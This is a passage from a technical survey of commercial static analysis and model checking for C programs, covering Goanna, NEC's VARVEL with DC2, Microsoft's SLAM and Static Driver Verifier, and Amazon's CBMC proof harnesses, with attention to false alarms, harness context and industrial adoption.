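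Even that small edit can be hard to make at a large company. Huuck found that hardly anyone there was allowed to change the build system and hardly anyone still fully understood it. Such a system may have started as a standard makefile and then had Perl scripts, special versions for different devices and calls to several compilers added to it. Some builds did not run to the end.

The group therefore wrote a wrapper that leaves the build unchanged. When the build calls a compiler, the wrapper records the call so that Goanna can later replay it with the analyser. The wrapper also detects the compiler and the target device, and finds their settings and header files. Huuck describes this part as a major piece of work in itself.

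Recording works because every C build, however complicated, ends in calls to a compiler, and those calls contain what the analyser needs. Makers of tests for AI models would need to find a similar step common to every user's system, and requests to the model are one candidate.

Bradley and colleagues report that the five code bases in the 2010 NIST exercise needed no configuration beyond that of a normal build, except for naming a database file to hold information about functions. All five used ordinary configuration scripts and makefiles, though, so the exercise did not test Goanna on the kind of build that Huuck complains about.

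### Plug-ins for the editor

Many programmers write, compile and debug in one program, an integrated development environment (IDE). Goanna Studio was a plug-in for two of these, Eclipse and Microsoft's Visual Studio. It had a click-through installer, and users chose settings with check boxes in the IDE. They could analyse one file or a whole project without switching windows.

The plug-ins needed more work after the first release. After Eclipse and Visual Studio, Huuck's group wrote plug-ins for the IDEs of several embedded compilers. Each IDE was built on slightly different ideas, and even a minor new version could remove an interface that the plug-in relied on. But the plug-ins could save customers much of the cost of training. Huuck wrote in 2013 that many organisations require formal training for a new tool, and that this often costs much more than the tool.

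*Got Bugs?* (2009), the launch notice on an Eclipse forum, advertised Goanna as a "sophisticated spell-checker for software" and offered a free 30-day trial.

### Keeping up with the compiler

Bradley, Cassez and colleagues timed the commercial version of Goanna on the mail server Dovecot, in a virtual machine with 2 GB of memory. Dovecot has 672 files averaging 322 lines each. Before compilation, the preprocessor pastes header files into each source file, raising the average to 2,685 lines. Goanna took 1.4 seconds per file on average, or about 16 minutes for the whole program, and more than half of the files took less than a second. Running time grew roughly in line with the size of the code. The researchers describe the running time as "well in the order of compile time" but give no compile time for the same machine.

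The version they timed did not include the refinement loop that removes impossible paths. In 2012, then, paying customers did not have it.

Huuck uses Android as an example of scale. Telecom companies had begun to include it in their nightly builds, which added about 6 million lines of C and C++, or 43 million after preprocessing, not counting applications. The companies wanted results by morning. Huuck gives no running time for Android, but at the Dovecot rate, 43 million lines would take a little over six hours on one machine.

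This was difficult because Goanna has to run so many small queries. It runs close to 500 million pattern queries on the syntax trees to label Android's control-flow graphs. At one millisecond each, these would take a single processor almost six days. The group stored the results of repeated sub-queries and wrote the most critical ones directly into the program. Pattern matching still took up to 20% of the running time, and the group often could not tell in advance whether a new optimisation would help or would slow down the automatic memory management of OCaml, the language they wrote Goanna in.

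Model checking also consists of many short questions, so the group replaced NuSMV with its own checker. NuSMV first encodes a model as a binary decision diagram, which can represent enormous numbers of states compactly. For graphs as small as Goanna's, the encoding took time and brought little benefit. The group's checker works directly on the graph's locations and reuses earlier answers. For example, once the use-after-free check has found the locations in `foo` that can lead to a use of `p`, a check for memory that the program allocates and never uses could look up the same set. The gain in speed was especially useful on larger models, where NuSMV had done poorly.

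By 2014 model checking took only 10% to 20% of a run's total time and was often faster than parsing, although the group had expected it to be the bottleneck. A faster model checker could therefore have shortened a run by at most a fifth.

Goanna also avoids repeating work between functions and between runs. It computes a short summary of each function, which may record whether the pointer it returns is null, not null, maybe null or unknown. When another function calls this one, Goanna uses the summary instead of analysing the body again. Suppose a programmer changes `find_user` so that it can return a null pointer. Its summary changes from "not null" to "maybe null", and a caller in an unedited file that uses the result without checking it now has a fault. On the next run, Goanna therefore analyses only the changed code and the code that depends on it.

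### What the programmer saw

On the command line, the warning about Dovecot's dead error handler looked like this in Fehnker's slides:

```
director-connection.c:655: warning: Goanna[RED-cmp-never] Comparison never holds
```

The warning follows gcc's layout of file, line number, the word "warning" and a message. Goanna adds only a tag in square brackets that names the check, here one for redundant code (RED). Nothing in the line refers to temporal logic. Goanna also sorted its warnings by severity.

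Goanna Studio could also show the path behind a warning. In the Eclipse plug-in catalogue, Red Lizard Software (2009) advertised a Path Simulator that led the user visually through the causes of a fault. Such a display needs a path, which a model checker returns whenever a program violates a formula. Goanna also used data-flow analysis, which follows information from one variable to another and typically returns no path, so Goanna Studio had less to show for those checks.

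A path display can also help a programmer recognise a false alarm. Someone who followed the impossible path through `foo` step by step could have noticed, without a solver, that `x` is still 10 when the path frees the memory.

Huuck considers it important that people can suppress a warning in later runs once they have decided it is false or not worth fixing. In the NIST exercise, Goanna gave almost the same number of warnings for each of the two versions of Wireshark. Without suppression, a team that had gone through the first list would have found most of it again in the second. But suppression relies on the first judgement staying correct, and a later change to the code can turn a harmless warning into a real fault.

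Goanna also had summary reports and a dashboard where users could classify warnings. Many of the reports concerned coding standards such as MISRA, a set of rules for C from the car industry, and CERT, a set of rules for secure programming. Goanna had more than 100 checks in 2010 and over 200 by 2013, and Red Lizard later advertised over 300.

A warning about a coding standard can be correct even when the code has no bug. One CERT recommendation is to put braces around the body of every `if`, `for` and `while`, even if the body is a single statement. A tool can see directly whether the braces are there, so impossible paths cannot cause a false alarm. Code without the braces may work perfectly well, but a company that has promised its customers to follow the standard still needs to know about it.

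### Five times the cost of the research

Huuck reports that turning Goanna into a product took around five times the resources of the initial research and prototyping. Besides the parser, the build recorder and the plug-ins, the group had to support different kinds of hardware, operating systems and embedded compilers, maintain several development branches, and test every night on tens of millions of lines of code. Huuck says that effort grew exponentially from prototype to first commercial release, but gives no figure other than the factor of five and doesn't break it down into staff, time or money. This is one team's estimate, and the ratio could be very different for another tool. Still, it suggests that a research group with a working prototype may have most of the work ahead of it.

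Huuck found that senior managers, rather than the developers who used Goanna, usually decided whether to buy it, with advice from technical staff. In small companies, individual developers occasionally made the decision. The managers wanted to solve problems such as missed release dates, poor product quality or a lack of skilled people. They also wanted to see whether the number of warnings was rising or falling, whether the code complied with a standard, and whether a version was good enough to release.

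Developers had a more immediate interest in an analyser because it can report a bug while the code is still on the screen. If a test team reports the same bug a day later, the developer has to interrupt other work and return to the old code. Huuck thinks users will accept some false alarms because they can investigate a few quickly, but only if most of the warnings are real.

These interests can conflict. A manager can follow the trend in warnings even if nobody fixes the individual bugs, and Huuck notes that companies often leave bugs unfixed. A bug that almost never occurs in practice may not matter much to the business. But the number of warnings also rises when a vendor adds checks and falls when developers suppress warnings, so a manager who watches only the total can mistake either for a change in the code.

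The licence fee was often a small part of what a customer spent. Training, integration with other tools and, above all, changes to workflow and infrastructure cost more. Somebody also had to look after the analyser, and it was not obvious whether this should be the build manager, the quality manager or each developer. Build recording reduced some of these costs, which helps explain why a vendor would put so much work into it even though it does not find bugs.

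All of this comes from people who were selling the tool. Huuck names large companies that used Goanna daily, including Siemens and Alstom, but reports no controlled study of users and no count of the warnings they fixed. The Eclipse catalogue has only two user reviews, a line of praise from 2010 and one that mentions the sale of the company.

There is somewhat more evidence on the fourth rule, that users should learn something new. Bradley, Cassez and colleagues used NIST's review of Dovecot warnings to count 25 true weaknesses for Goanna and 12, 10 and 2 for other tools. They put Goanna's false positives, including trivial findings, at less than 40%. But NIST had warned against using its small, uneven sample to rate tools, and Bradley, Cassez and colleagues cautioned in their paper that results from one program don't support a general conclusion.

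### From Red Lizard to Synopsys and IAR

Huuck founded Red Lizard Software in 2009 to sell what NICTA had developed, and ran it as chief executive from 2012, according to Semiconductor Engineering's page *Ralf Huuck*. The company reached customers partly through other companies' products. Dynamic Business reported that it was one of about 50 partners worldwide that released software together with Visual Studio 2010.

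In August 2014 NICTA licensed the technology for a seven-figure sum to another maker of programming tools. According to the announcement, published by the distributor Indes as *Goanna agrees OEM static analysis technology license* (2014), the technology was expected to reach tens of thousands of new users. The licence was not exclusive, so Red Lizard could keep selling Goanna and look for a buyer.

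The buyer was Synopsys, a large American maker of chip-design software, which announced the purchase on 18 December 2015 without giving a price. Synopsys already owned Coverity, a leading competitor of Goanna, and planned to use Goanna's technology to improve Coverity's analysis, add MISRA checks and make it easier for customers to write their own checks (Synopsys, 2015). Huuck also joined Synopsys.

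The 2014 announcement described the unnamed licensee only as one of the leading independent vendors of software "for programming of processors in embedded systems". It was almost certainly IAR Systems, a Swedish company that sells a compiler and IDE for embedded processors. IAR Systems' *Annual Report 2014* (2015) describes the company in nearly the same words and reports around 46,000 customers. In February 2015, six months after the licence, IAR Systems launched an analyser called C-STAT inside its IDE (IAR Systems, 2015). The copyright notice in IAR's *C-STAT Static Analysis* (2025) names both IAR and Synopsys, though this would be weak evidence on its own because Synopsys also owned Coverity.

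The names of the checks are stronger evidence. Of the 55 checks that Goanna ran for NIST in 2010, 42 appear under the same name in IAR's *Summary of checks* for C-STAT. These include names with unusual abbreviations, such as `ATH-cmp-unsign-neg` and `MEM-malloc-sizeof-ptr`, and also `RED-cmp-never`, the check that produced the Dovecot warning. Four more have the same words in a different order. Two companies are unlikely to have arrived at such a list independently. But the names don't show how much of Goanna's model checker C-STAT still uses.

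IAR Systems' *C-STAT Static Analysis Guide* (2019) rates each check for the severity of the problem and the certainty that a warning reflects a true error. The published descriptions of Goanna do not mention such ratings. A C-STAT check with low severity and medium certainty may flag safe but unusual code, and a busy programmer can leave its warnings for later. However, every warning from a check gets the same certainty rating, no matter how clear or doubtful the individual case is.

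Programmers can suppress a C-STAT warning with a directive in the source code. This keeps the decision beside the line it concerns, where anyone reading the file can see it, but programmers have to edit the code just for the analyser, which Goanna's users had been reluctant to do.

For nightly builds, IAR recommends comparing the number of messages with earlier builds and looking for new errors if it has gone up. This takes almost no effort, but the number may not rise if a programmer fixes one fault and introduces another between builds. IAR also warns in the guide that the exact number can depend on the order in which C-STAT analyses the files, and may differ between the IDE and the command line. A team relying on the comparison therefore has to run the analysis the same way every night.

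## NEC's VARVEL and Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier: who supplies the missing context

Goanna's solver could refute a false warning only if the contradiction lay in code that the analysis covered. Many false alarms instead arise because the checker starts in the middle of a program, has no information about the rest, and allows for things that the rest never does. Both NEC and Microsoft had this problem with the C model checkers they put into industrial use. NEC at first asked users for the missing facts and later had its tool infer them. Microsoft limited its tool to device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to hardware, and wrote the facts down in advance.

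### VARVEL and the function without its callers

A short function is enough to cause the problem:

```
int level[8];

int next_level(int k) {
    int i = k + 1;
    return level[i];
}
```

The array has elements 0 to 7, so the function is safe if `k` is between −1 and 6. Suppose the rest of the program only passes 0 to 6. A checker that starts at `next_level` lets `k` take any value and reports 7 as a counterexample, which is a false alarm.

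NEC's VARVEL treats every function as a possible starting point, because large programs are too big to search whole. Its SAT solver looks for values that satisfy both a formula for how variables change and a formula for the error. F-Soft, the prototype behind VARVEL, unrolls programs differently from CBMC. It divides a program into numbered blocks of statements without branches, and each step of the search executes one block. Recording which block is running takes only seven bits for a program of 100 blocks. A loop returns to an earlier block number, so the tool doesn't have to copy the loop body, but the number of steps is still limited.

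In *F-Soft*, Ivančić, Yang and colleagues (2005) report that working block by block was typically 25% faster than working statement by statement. They also calculated each variable's range beforehand, which let them reduce the size of the model by 60% on average in their examples. The counter in the four-element array loop, for instance, never exceeds 5, so it needs only three bits instead of 32.

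The first version of VARVEL, in 2007, looked for four types of runtime error, which are faults that appear only with particular values, such as reading through a null pointer or past the end of an array. A viewer in the Eclipse IDE showed the lines leading to the error in the source code, with the values of the variables at each line. For `next_level`, it would show `k` = 7 and then `i` = 8. A programmer who knows the callers can see from these values that the case never arises.

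Users could also prevent such an alarm by stating, before a run, which values an argument can take or which values a function without source code can return. If they state that `k` is between 0 and 6, the alarm disappears and the search has fewer cases to cover. But somebody has to know the condition, and a wrong one hides real faults, just as an overly restrictive harness does.

In 2007 a specialist usually supplied the missing context. NEC ran VARVEL as a service for projects within its group, and specialists checked the code and reported the results. Several projects had tried the service, and it had found faults that ordinary testing would have missed. Project teams did not have to learn model checking, but every check took up a specialist's time. NEC planned to build VARVEL into its own IDE for embedded software later.

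### Inferring the missing facts

NEC's researchers then automated part of the specialist's work with a method called DC2, short for "Depth Cut-off and Design Constraint generation". A patent by Maeda, Ivancic and colleagues (2014), *Scope Bounding with Automated Specification Inference for Scalable Software Model Checking*, describes the method. DC2 first limits how much code the checker analyzes. At a depth of 1, the checker analyzes the starting function and the functions it calls directly. DC2 replaces each deeper call with a stand-in, called a stub.

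Cutting the program up makes the search faster but removes even more context. To replace the lost context, a quick analysis of the whole program infers a precondition for each function, which is a condition its inputs should satisfy. In `next_level`, the read of `level[i]` is safe only if `i` is at least 0 and less than 8. The analysis works backward from this condition, much as Goanna does along a single path, and infers the precondition that `k + 1` is at least 0 and less than 8.

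DC2 uses the precondition in two ways. When the checker starts at `next_level`, it assumes the condition holds, which removes the false alarm. When it starts at another function that calls `next_level`, it checks the condition at the call. If some function contains `next_level(7)`, the checker reports the fault there, which is probably where a programmer would fix it.

The inferred conditions are likely but not certain to be right. The analysis mostly compares conditions by how they are written, because computing exact ones for a whole program would take too long. A condition that is too strict may fail at a harmless call, which a person then sees, while one that is too loose leaves some false alarms in place. Maeda and colleagues concede that DC2 can miss a fault if it assumes a wrong condition and no check higher up exposes it, but they report that this was not a problem in practice.

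The stubs need some care too. Suppose `fail` prints a message and stops the program:

```
if (p == NULL)
    fail("out of memory");
*p = 1;
```

If the stub for `fail` just returns, the checker continues to the last line with a null pointer and raises a false alarm. DC2 analyzes each function it replaces with a stub. If the function calls `exit` or `free`, the stub does too. Otherwise, the stub changes only the variables that the original can change. Goanna had also raised false alarms over such functions. DC2 can often avoid them without notes from the user if it has the function's source code.

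The third part of *DC2*, by Ivancic, Balakrishnan and colleagues, uses each alarm that a user rejects to refine the inferred conditions automatically, so one rejection can also prevent other alarms with the same cause. In Goanna, suppressing a warning only hid it. The patent adds a database of earlier runs, which the next run can use to reduce the depth for a function if the checker ran out of time on it, or to include more code if the checker finished quickly but had to assume that some checks were safe. A user may reject a real fault and so put a wrong assumption into later runs, though the checks at the callers may still expose it.

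### More faults, but no count of false alarms

Maeda and colleagues ran VARVEL with and without DC2 on five programs. They used a depth of 1, allowed 800 seconds per function, and did not correct any inferred conditions by hand. In the table, the first number in each pair is the result without DC2.

| Program | Functions finished in time | Likely bugs | Likely bugs that span several functions |
|---|---|---|---|
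| thttpd | 68% → 96% | 0 → 5 | 0 → 3 |
| GenericNQS | 82% → 94% | 6 → 6 | 2 → 2 |
| libupnp | 81% → 98% | 8 → 19 | 0 → 8 |
| NEC product A (developer tool) | 89% → 96% | 8 → 11 | 1 → 6 |
| NEC product B (business application) | 88% → 91% | 14 → 22 | 3 → 9 |

The total rose from 36 likely bugs to 63, and 22 of the 27 additional ones span more than one function. DC2 helped VARVEL find more of these bugs, even though it hides code from the checker, because without it the models were often so large that VARVEL ran out of time before finding anything. Many of the bugs VARVEL did find without DC2 were shallow, such as using the result of `malloc` without checking that the allocation had succeeded. In a preliminary test on libupnp, VARVEL found more bugs at a depth of 1 than at a depth of 0, but it finished analyzing fewer functions at depths of 2 and 3.

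One of the new bugs in libupnp was in its error handling. A function that should set up a text string could fail after an earlier step had stored 0, the code for success. The function then went to its error handler but still returned 0. Its caller continued as if the string were ready and passed an uninitialised pointer to another function, which requires a valid one. VARVEL found this path even though it had only stubs for two of the functions involved, which were beyond the cut-off.

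"Likely bugs" are counterexamples that the researchers inspected and thought worth reporting to the developers. The patent does not give the number of counterexamples they rejected, so the experiment shows that DC2 helped VARVEL finish more functions and find more faults, but not that it reduced false alarms. In *Scalable and scope-bounded software verification in Varvel*, however, Ivančić, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) say that DC2 is precise enough to avoid false alarms in practice. They also report that NEC had used VARVEL industrially "for a number of years" and had applied it to numerous large projects.

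By then the group had also worked on making counterexamples easier to understand. Ivančić and colleagues discuss path slicing, which looks only at the path that leads to an error, so it can leave out statements that don't affect that path, even if they matter to the program in general.

### One locking rule in SLAM

VARVEL was meant for C programs in general, so NEC had to infer what each program expected of its functions. Windows device drivers, by contrast, all call the same Windows functions, and Windows has rules about how to call them. Microsoft Research began a project called SLAM in early 2000 to check automatically whether C programs follow such rules (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004, *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*).

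One rule concerns spinlocks, which stop two processors from changing the same data at once. A driver must acquire and release a spinlock in strict alternation. If it acquires the lock twice in a row, it can end up waiting forever for itself. Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, explain the method on an example that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

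```
KeInitializeSpinLock(&lock);
if (x > 0)
    KeAcquireSpinLock(&lock, &irql);
count = count + 1;
if (x > 0)
    KeReleaseSpinLock(&lock, irql);
```

The code is correct because either both calls happen or neither does. The rule is a small program in a C-like language. It stores whether the lock is locked, updates this at each call, and signals an error if the driver acquires a locked lock or releases an unlocked one. SLAM inserts the rule into the driver and checks whether any execution can reach the error.

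SLAM then replaces the driver with a much simpler program in which every variable is either true or false. This step is called predicate abstraction, because each variable stands for one statement, or predicate, about the original program. At first there is only one, "the lock is locked":

```
locked = false;
if (*) { if (locked) error(); locked = true; }
if (*) { if (!locked) error(); locked = false; }
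```

The star means that execution can go either way. The abstract program has no information about `x`, and it omits the line that changes `count` because that line is irrelevant to the rule. A model checker searches this program and finds an error in which execution skips the first block, enters the second, and releases a lock that has not been acquired.

SLAM next follows the same path through the real C code. To skip the first block, `x > 0` must be false, and to enter the second it must be true. No value of `x` does both, so the counterexample is false. Goanna would exclude this path with an observer. SLAM instead adds the missing fact to the model, as a second variable for "x is greater than 0":

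```
locked = false;
if (positive) { if (locked) error(); locked = true; }
if (positive) { if (!locked) error(); locked = false; }
```

The value of `positive` is unknown, but the model checker now has to use the same value in both places. If `positive` is true, the program locks and then unlocks. If it is false, the program does neither. The error is unreachable, so SLAM reports that the driver obeys the rule.

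This result is a proof if the rule and the model of Windows are right, because the abstract program can do everything the real one can. SLAM may keep adding facts without reaching an answer, so Microsoft's tool stops a run after a time limit.

Another engine, F-Soft, could also check this rule. In 2005 tests, Ivančić and colleagues used it to check the rule on a serial-port driver of about 32,000 lines from a Windows driver kit. They proved 72 of 93 functions correct in about two hours and found no bugs.

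### What Microsoft wrote in advance

Ball, Levin and Rajamani warn that the usual description of model checking as "push-button" technology leaves out most of the work. In 2002 Microsoft formed a team in its Windows division to do that work for drivers. The product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV), consists of SLAM, a set of rules, a model of the operating system, and scripts.

SDV's model supplies the context that VARVEL's users had to state. A driver has no main function, because Windows calls it through multiple entry points. SDV therefore adds a harness that calls any one of them, or several in sequence for rules that need it. Stubs replace the Windows functions that the driver calls. If a real function can succeed or fail, its stub can return either result, so SLAM also checks what the driver does after a failure. People wrote these stubs and could decide what each one needed to include,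 whereas DC2 has to work this out from the code.

Writing the rules was hard at first. The SDV team drafted them with help from experts on the driver interfaces, tested them on drivers with planted bugs, ran them on real Windows drivers, and discussed the results with the drivers' owners. A senior manager said at the time, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." In 2007 the team wrote guidelines and handed the work to two software engineers with no background in formal verification. Summer interns later wrote rules too, and every one of them wrote rules that found real bugs.

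SDV 2.0, which Microsoft released with Windows 7 in 2009, had more than 210 rules. Verification experts wrote only 60 of them, and engineers and interns wrote or reworked the other 150. The experts had built the rule language, the guidelines and the first examples, which let other people extend the set. A team that tests AI models for many customers could divide the work similarly if the customers' systems have enough in common.

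Microsoft also controlled the driver interface. Its designers wrote the rules for a newer interface, the Windows Driver Framework (WDF), while they were designing it. If a rule was awkward to express, they tried to change the interface to make checking easier. NEC's researchers had to work with each program as it was already written.

### What "under 4% false alarms" counts

*SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of a new version of the engine on 69 drivers that use the older interface, the Windows Driver Model (WDM). The team checked each driver against 83 rules, for a total of 5,727 checks. The drivers had between 1,000 and 30,000 lines. Some came with Windows, some were samples from the driver kit, and others were test drivers with planted defects.

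| | SDV 1.6, old engine | SDV 2.0, old engine | SDV 2.0, new engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Checks without a useful result | 285 (6%) | 123 (2.1%) | 187 (3.3%) |
| Defects reported | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| Reported defects that were false | 31 (19.7%) | 51 (9.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The paper's main claim is that false alarms fell from 25.7% to under 4%. These figures include checks that gave no useful result, although the developer sees no warning in those cases. They also appear to be sums of two percentages with different bases: 6% of checks plus 19.7% of reported defects gives 25.7%, and 3.3% plus 0.4% gives 3.7%. The last row of the table is more useful to a developer who has to read the reports. It shows an even larger improvement, from about one false report in five to one in 256.

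Only some of this came from better reasoning. When the new engine replaced the old one in SDV 2.0, only 5 of the old false reports turned into proofs. In 36 cases the new engine ran out of time or memory, and in 11 it gave up. A developer is better off with no answer than with a false one, but the code in those cases remains unchecked.

The new engine's main technical change was to abstract several statements together. For example, after `x = y; x = x + 1;`, `x` cannot equal `y + 2`. To prove this, an engine that abstracts each assignment separately needs a fact about the value of `x` between them, while the new engine can treat the pair as a single step. If the first contradiction it finds in a path doesn't help, the new engine also looks for others in the same path.

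SDV 1.6 reported 300 defects in 51 drivers that use the kernel-mode part of WDF, and 75 of those reports were false. SDV 2.0 reported 271 defects, none of them false, whether it used the old engine or the new one. Ball and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better rules and a better model of the operating system. The two versions used different numbers of rules, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is good evidence that missing or wrong context caused most of the 75 false reports.

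The planted defects make the percentages look better than they might in daily use, because each one the tool finds adds a true report. *The Static Driver Verifier Research Platform* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2016) nevertheless advertises "less than 4% false alarms on real drivers". Ball, Levin and Rajamani give more modest figures for SDV 2.0: 90% of reported defects were real for WDM drivers and 98% for WDF drivers. These figures are probably safer to rely on, and still far better than the roughly one false report in two that Gadelha and colleagues considered normal for large systems.

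The new engine also missed faults, even though its method is meant to cover every path. When Ball and colleagues compared it with YOGI, another Microsoft engine, on the WDM drivers, it found 18 real defects that YOGI missed but missed two that YOGI found. The old engine had sometimes declared code correct because its model wrongly excluded possible executions. The researchers noticed such mistakes only because they could run different engines on the same rules and drivers.

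### How SDV reached driver developers

Microsoft shipped SDV with its driver kit, and developers could start it from a menu in Visual Studio. They only had to supply the driver's build script. For each broken rule, SDV showed a path through the driver that led to the violation.

SDV was much slower than an analyser like Goanna. Checking 100 drivers, 450,000 lines in total, against 80 rules took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, or 18 minutes for an average driver of 4,500 lines. At the rate measured on Dovecot, Goanna would need about 20 seconds for 4,500 lines, although the machines and the checks were different. SDV was therefore better suited to checking drivers before release than at every compilation.

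Microsoft's own drivers could not ship with Windows 7 until SDV found no violations. Microsoft ran SDV after all its other tools, and SDV still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed them all. An early version had already found about one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers, which mattered because outside developers often copy code from the samples.

Other companies also had a reason to use SDV, because Microsoft at one time required results from it or from the simpler Code Analysis tool before certifying drivers for Windows Server. But Ball, Levin and Rajamani had no reliable data on the bugs SDV found in those companies' drivers, so the measured success is that of Microsoft's own developers, who could ask the tool's makers for help and had to fix what it found.

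### The price of a narrow domain

Hundreds of rules and a model of Windows were worth writing for Microsoft because thousands of drivers would use them. Driver developers benefited without having to write specifications. The context was also better than what a tool could infer from one driver's code, since it came from people who knew how Windows behaves. If a company's programs have no common interface, the same work would have to be justified by a single product, and inferring the context, as NEC did, makes more sense.

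The advantage was limited to the domain SDV was built for. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues found in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* that SDV was difficult to extend to new classes of drivers, which had no harness or stubs. Without them, SDV produced false alarms or could not handle the size of the problem. It had similar trouble with memory corruption, which can occur at almost any line, not just at calls to Windows. According to Microsoft's *Determining if Static Driver Verifier supports your driver or library*, results were also worse for drivers that had more than 100,000 lines or used libraries SDV had not processed, and SDV did not support drivers that combined two interfaces.

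Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* states that the company no longer supports SDV and has left it out of the driver kit for Windows 24H2, though developers can still run it with an older kit. Its replacement is CodeQL, a tool from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub that stores code in a kind of database and finds faults by querying it. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* explains that CodeQL works on more kinds of driver projects, has a dedicated maintenance team, and lets developers write their own queries. Drivers now need CodeQL results for certification.

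Microsoft acknowledges in the announcement that CodeQL does not yet offer the same queries and user experience as SDV. This is partly because CodeQL cannot read SDV's rules. Microsoft had more than 470 of them by 2011, all in a language made for SLAM. Microsoft wrote a converter for the suppressions that developers had added for Code Analysis, but has to write new queries to replace SDV's rules.

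## Amazon's use of CBMC: proofs that look like unit tests

Microsoft's experts could write the rules of Windows once and apply them to thousands of drivers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, wanted to check its own C libraries, but nobody had written rules for those. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* explains that such rules are rare because developers on a deadline have no time to write careful specifications, and verification specialists do not know the code well enough to write them quickly.

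Chong and colleagues describe how Amazon's verification team used CBMC to check AWS C Common, an open-source library of basic data structures that other Amazon software builds on, including a widely used encryption kit. The team wrote the specification in C, put it in the library's own source files and asked the developers to review it, whereas Goanna's makers kept the specification out of the programmer's sight. The team kept CBMC's unwinding assertions on, so a clean result covered every execution that the harness allowed.

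### The harness in five parts

One of the library's data structures is the array list, an array that grows as a program adds items. Its main fields are `data`, a pointer to the memory; `current_size`, the size of that memory in bytes; `length`, the number of items; and `item_size`, the size of each item in bytes. The function `aws_array_list_get_at_ptr` finds the item at a given index. If the index is less than `length`, the function multiplies the index by `item_size`, adds the result to `data` and gives the caller that address. Otherwise it returns an error.

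A unit test might build a list of three items and ask for the last one. The harness looks similar, as this version with shortened names shows:

```
void get_at_ptr_harness() {
    struct array_list list;              // 1. the data structure
    assume(is_bounded(&list));
    allocate_data(&list);

    void **val = may_fail_malloc();      // 2. the other inputs
    size_t index;

    assume(is_valid(&list));             // 3. preconditions
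    assume(val != NULL);

    int r = get_at_ptr(&list, val, index);   // 4. the call

    if (r == SUCCESS)                    // 5. postconditions
        assert(list.data != NULL && index < list.length);
    assert(is_valid(&list));
}
```

1. The harness declares a list without filling in its fields. CBMC lets a variable without a value hold any value, so this is every possible list at once. Two helper functions limit its size, so that the search can finish, and give it some memory.
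2. The other inputs get the same treatment. `index` can be any number the type can hold.
3. Each `assume` tells CBMC to disregard executions in which the condition is false. Here the list must be well formed, and the caller must have provided somewhere to put the answer.
4. The harness calls the function once.
5. Each `assert` states what must be true afterwards. If the call succeeded, the index was within the list, and the list is still well formed either way.

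CBMC then searches for a list and an index that meet the assumptions and break an assertion. It also looks for errors inside the function, such as an access outside allocated memory.

The team first tried to convert existing unit tests by replacing their fixed values with arbitrary ones. This was hard because the fields of a data structure depend on each other (for instance, a list's length cannot exceed its capacity). The resulting harnesses were also difficult to explain to developers. The team instead started with arbitrary values and then added each assumption on its own line.

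Chong and colleagues like this style because developers can "execute" a proof in their heads. But as Priya, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), developers cannot execute it on a computer. The C standard doesn't define what a program does if it reads `index` before setting it, so the harness has a defined meaning only in CBMC. Priya and colleagues replaced these uninitialized declarations with explicit calls that return an arbitrary value, which let them run most of the same harnesses under other tools.

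Most of the specification is in `is_valid`, an ordinary C function that returns true or false. For an array list it requires four things:

- `length` times `item_size` fits in the type that holds sizes.
- `current_size` is at least as large as that product.
- `data` points to `current_size` bytes of usable memory, or is null if the size is zero.
- `item_size` is greater than zero.

The developers discussed the third condition at length. Some thought the pointer of an empty list did not matter, while others felt just as strongly that it had to be null. The library's code had presumably reflected both views before anyone had to write one down.

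### A billion items in 64 bytes

The first condition guards against an arithmetic error. When a program creates an array list, the library multiplies the requested number of items by the size of each to calculate how much memory to reserve. Suppose sizes are 32-bit numbers, and a program asks for 2³⁰ + 1 items (a little over a billion) of 64 bytes each. The product is 2³⁶ + 64. A 32-bit number can hold only the remainder after division by 2³², which is 64 because 2³⁶ is a multiple of 2³². The library would therefore reserve only 64 bytes, enough for one item.

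`is_valid` uses a multiplication function that reports an overflow. With ordinary multiplication, it would accept a list with that length, because the product would again be 64, `current_size` is 64, and the memory contains 64 bytes. A call to `get_at_ptr` with index 1 would then succeed, because 1 is less than a billion, and return an address just past the end of the memory.

The team found ten overflow problems in the library, many of which extensive testing had missed. They wrote a set of safe arithmetic functions and used them wherever CBMC reported a possible overflow, without first debating whether the reported execution was likely. A fix this easy can take less time than deciding whether the alarm is false.

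The proofs also showed where the safe functions were unnecessary. In `get_at_ptr`, the index is less than `length`, and `length` times `item_size` is known to fit. The index times `item_size` therefore fits too, so ordinary multiplication is enough.

### Contracts that ordinary tests can check

A harness shows that a function behaves correctly if its preconditions hold. It does not show that the rest of the program respects them. NEC's DC2 had its model checker test inferred conditions at each call. Amazon's team wrote the conditions into the function itself as a contract:

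```
PRECONDITION(is_valid(list));
PRECONDITION(val != NULL);
```

Similar lines before each return state the postconditions. In test runs and debugging builds, these lines become ordinary assertions, so every existing test of the library also tests the specification, as do the tests of other projects that use it. After the team added contracts to AWS C Common, tests in another Amazon library, AWS C IO, turned out to be passing inconsistent data, and its developers confirmed the mistake.

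The safeguard is weaker than the proof it supports. The proof covers every list that meets the preconditions, but the assertions check only the lists that occur in tests, so they will miss a caller that breaks a precondition in an untested situation.

Contracts written in C are longer than they would be in a specification language, and C cannot express some properties at all. Chong and colleagues accepted these limits because developers had nothing new to learn. By August 2019, the developers had added 89 contracts to their own code.

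### Proofs under review and in the build pipeline

Amazon's team submitted each proof to the library's repository as a proposed change, like any other code. Developers questioned the proofs' assumptions, suggested further properties to check and answered questions about what the code was meant to do.

The team also decided how to handle findings that were correct but harmless. An unsigned number in C that grows too large wraps round to zero, and programmers sometimes rely on this, as in a hash function that needs only the low digits of its result. CBMC still reports the overflow. Before suppressing a report, the team asked the developers to confirm that they had intended the overflow, and thirteen overflows were annotated this way. This is a better basis for suppression than one programmer's wish to clear a list, because someone who knows the code makes the judgement and a second person has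 asked for it.

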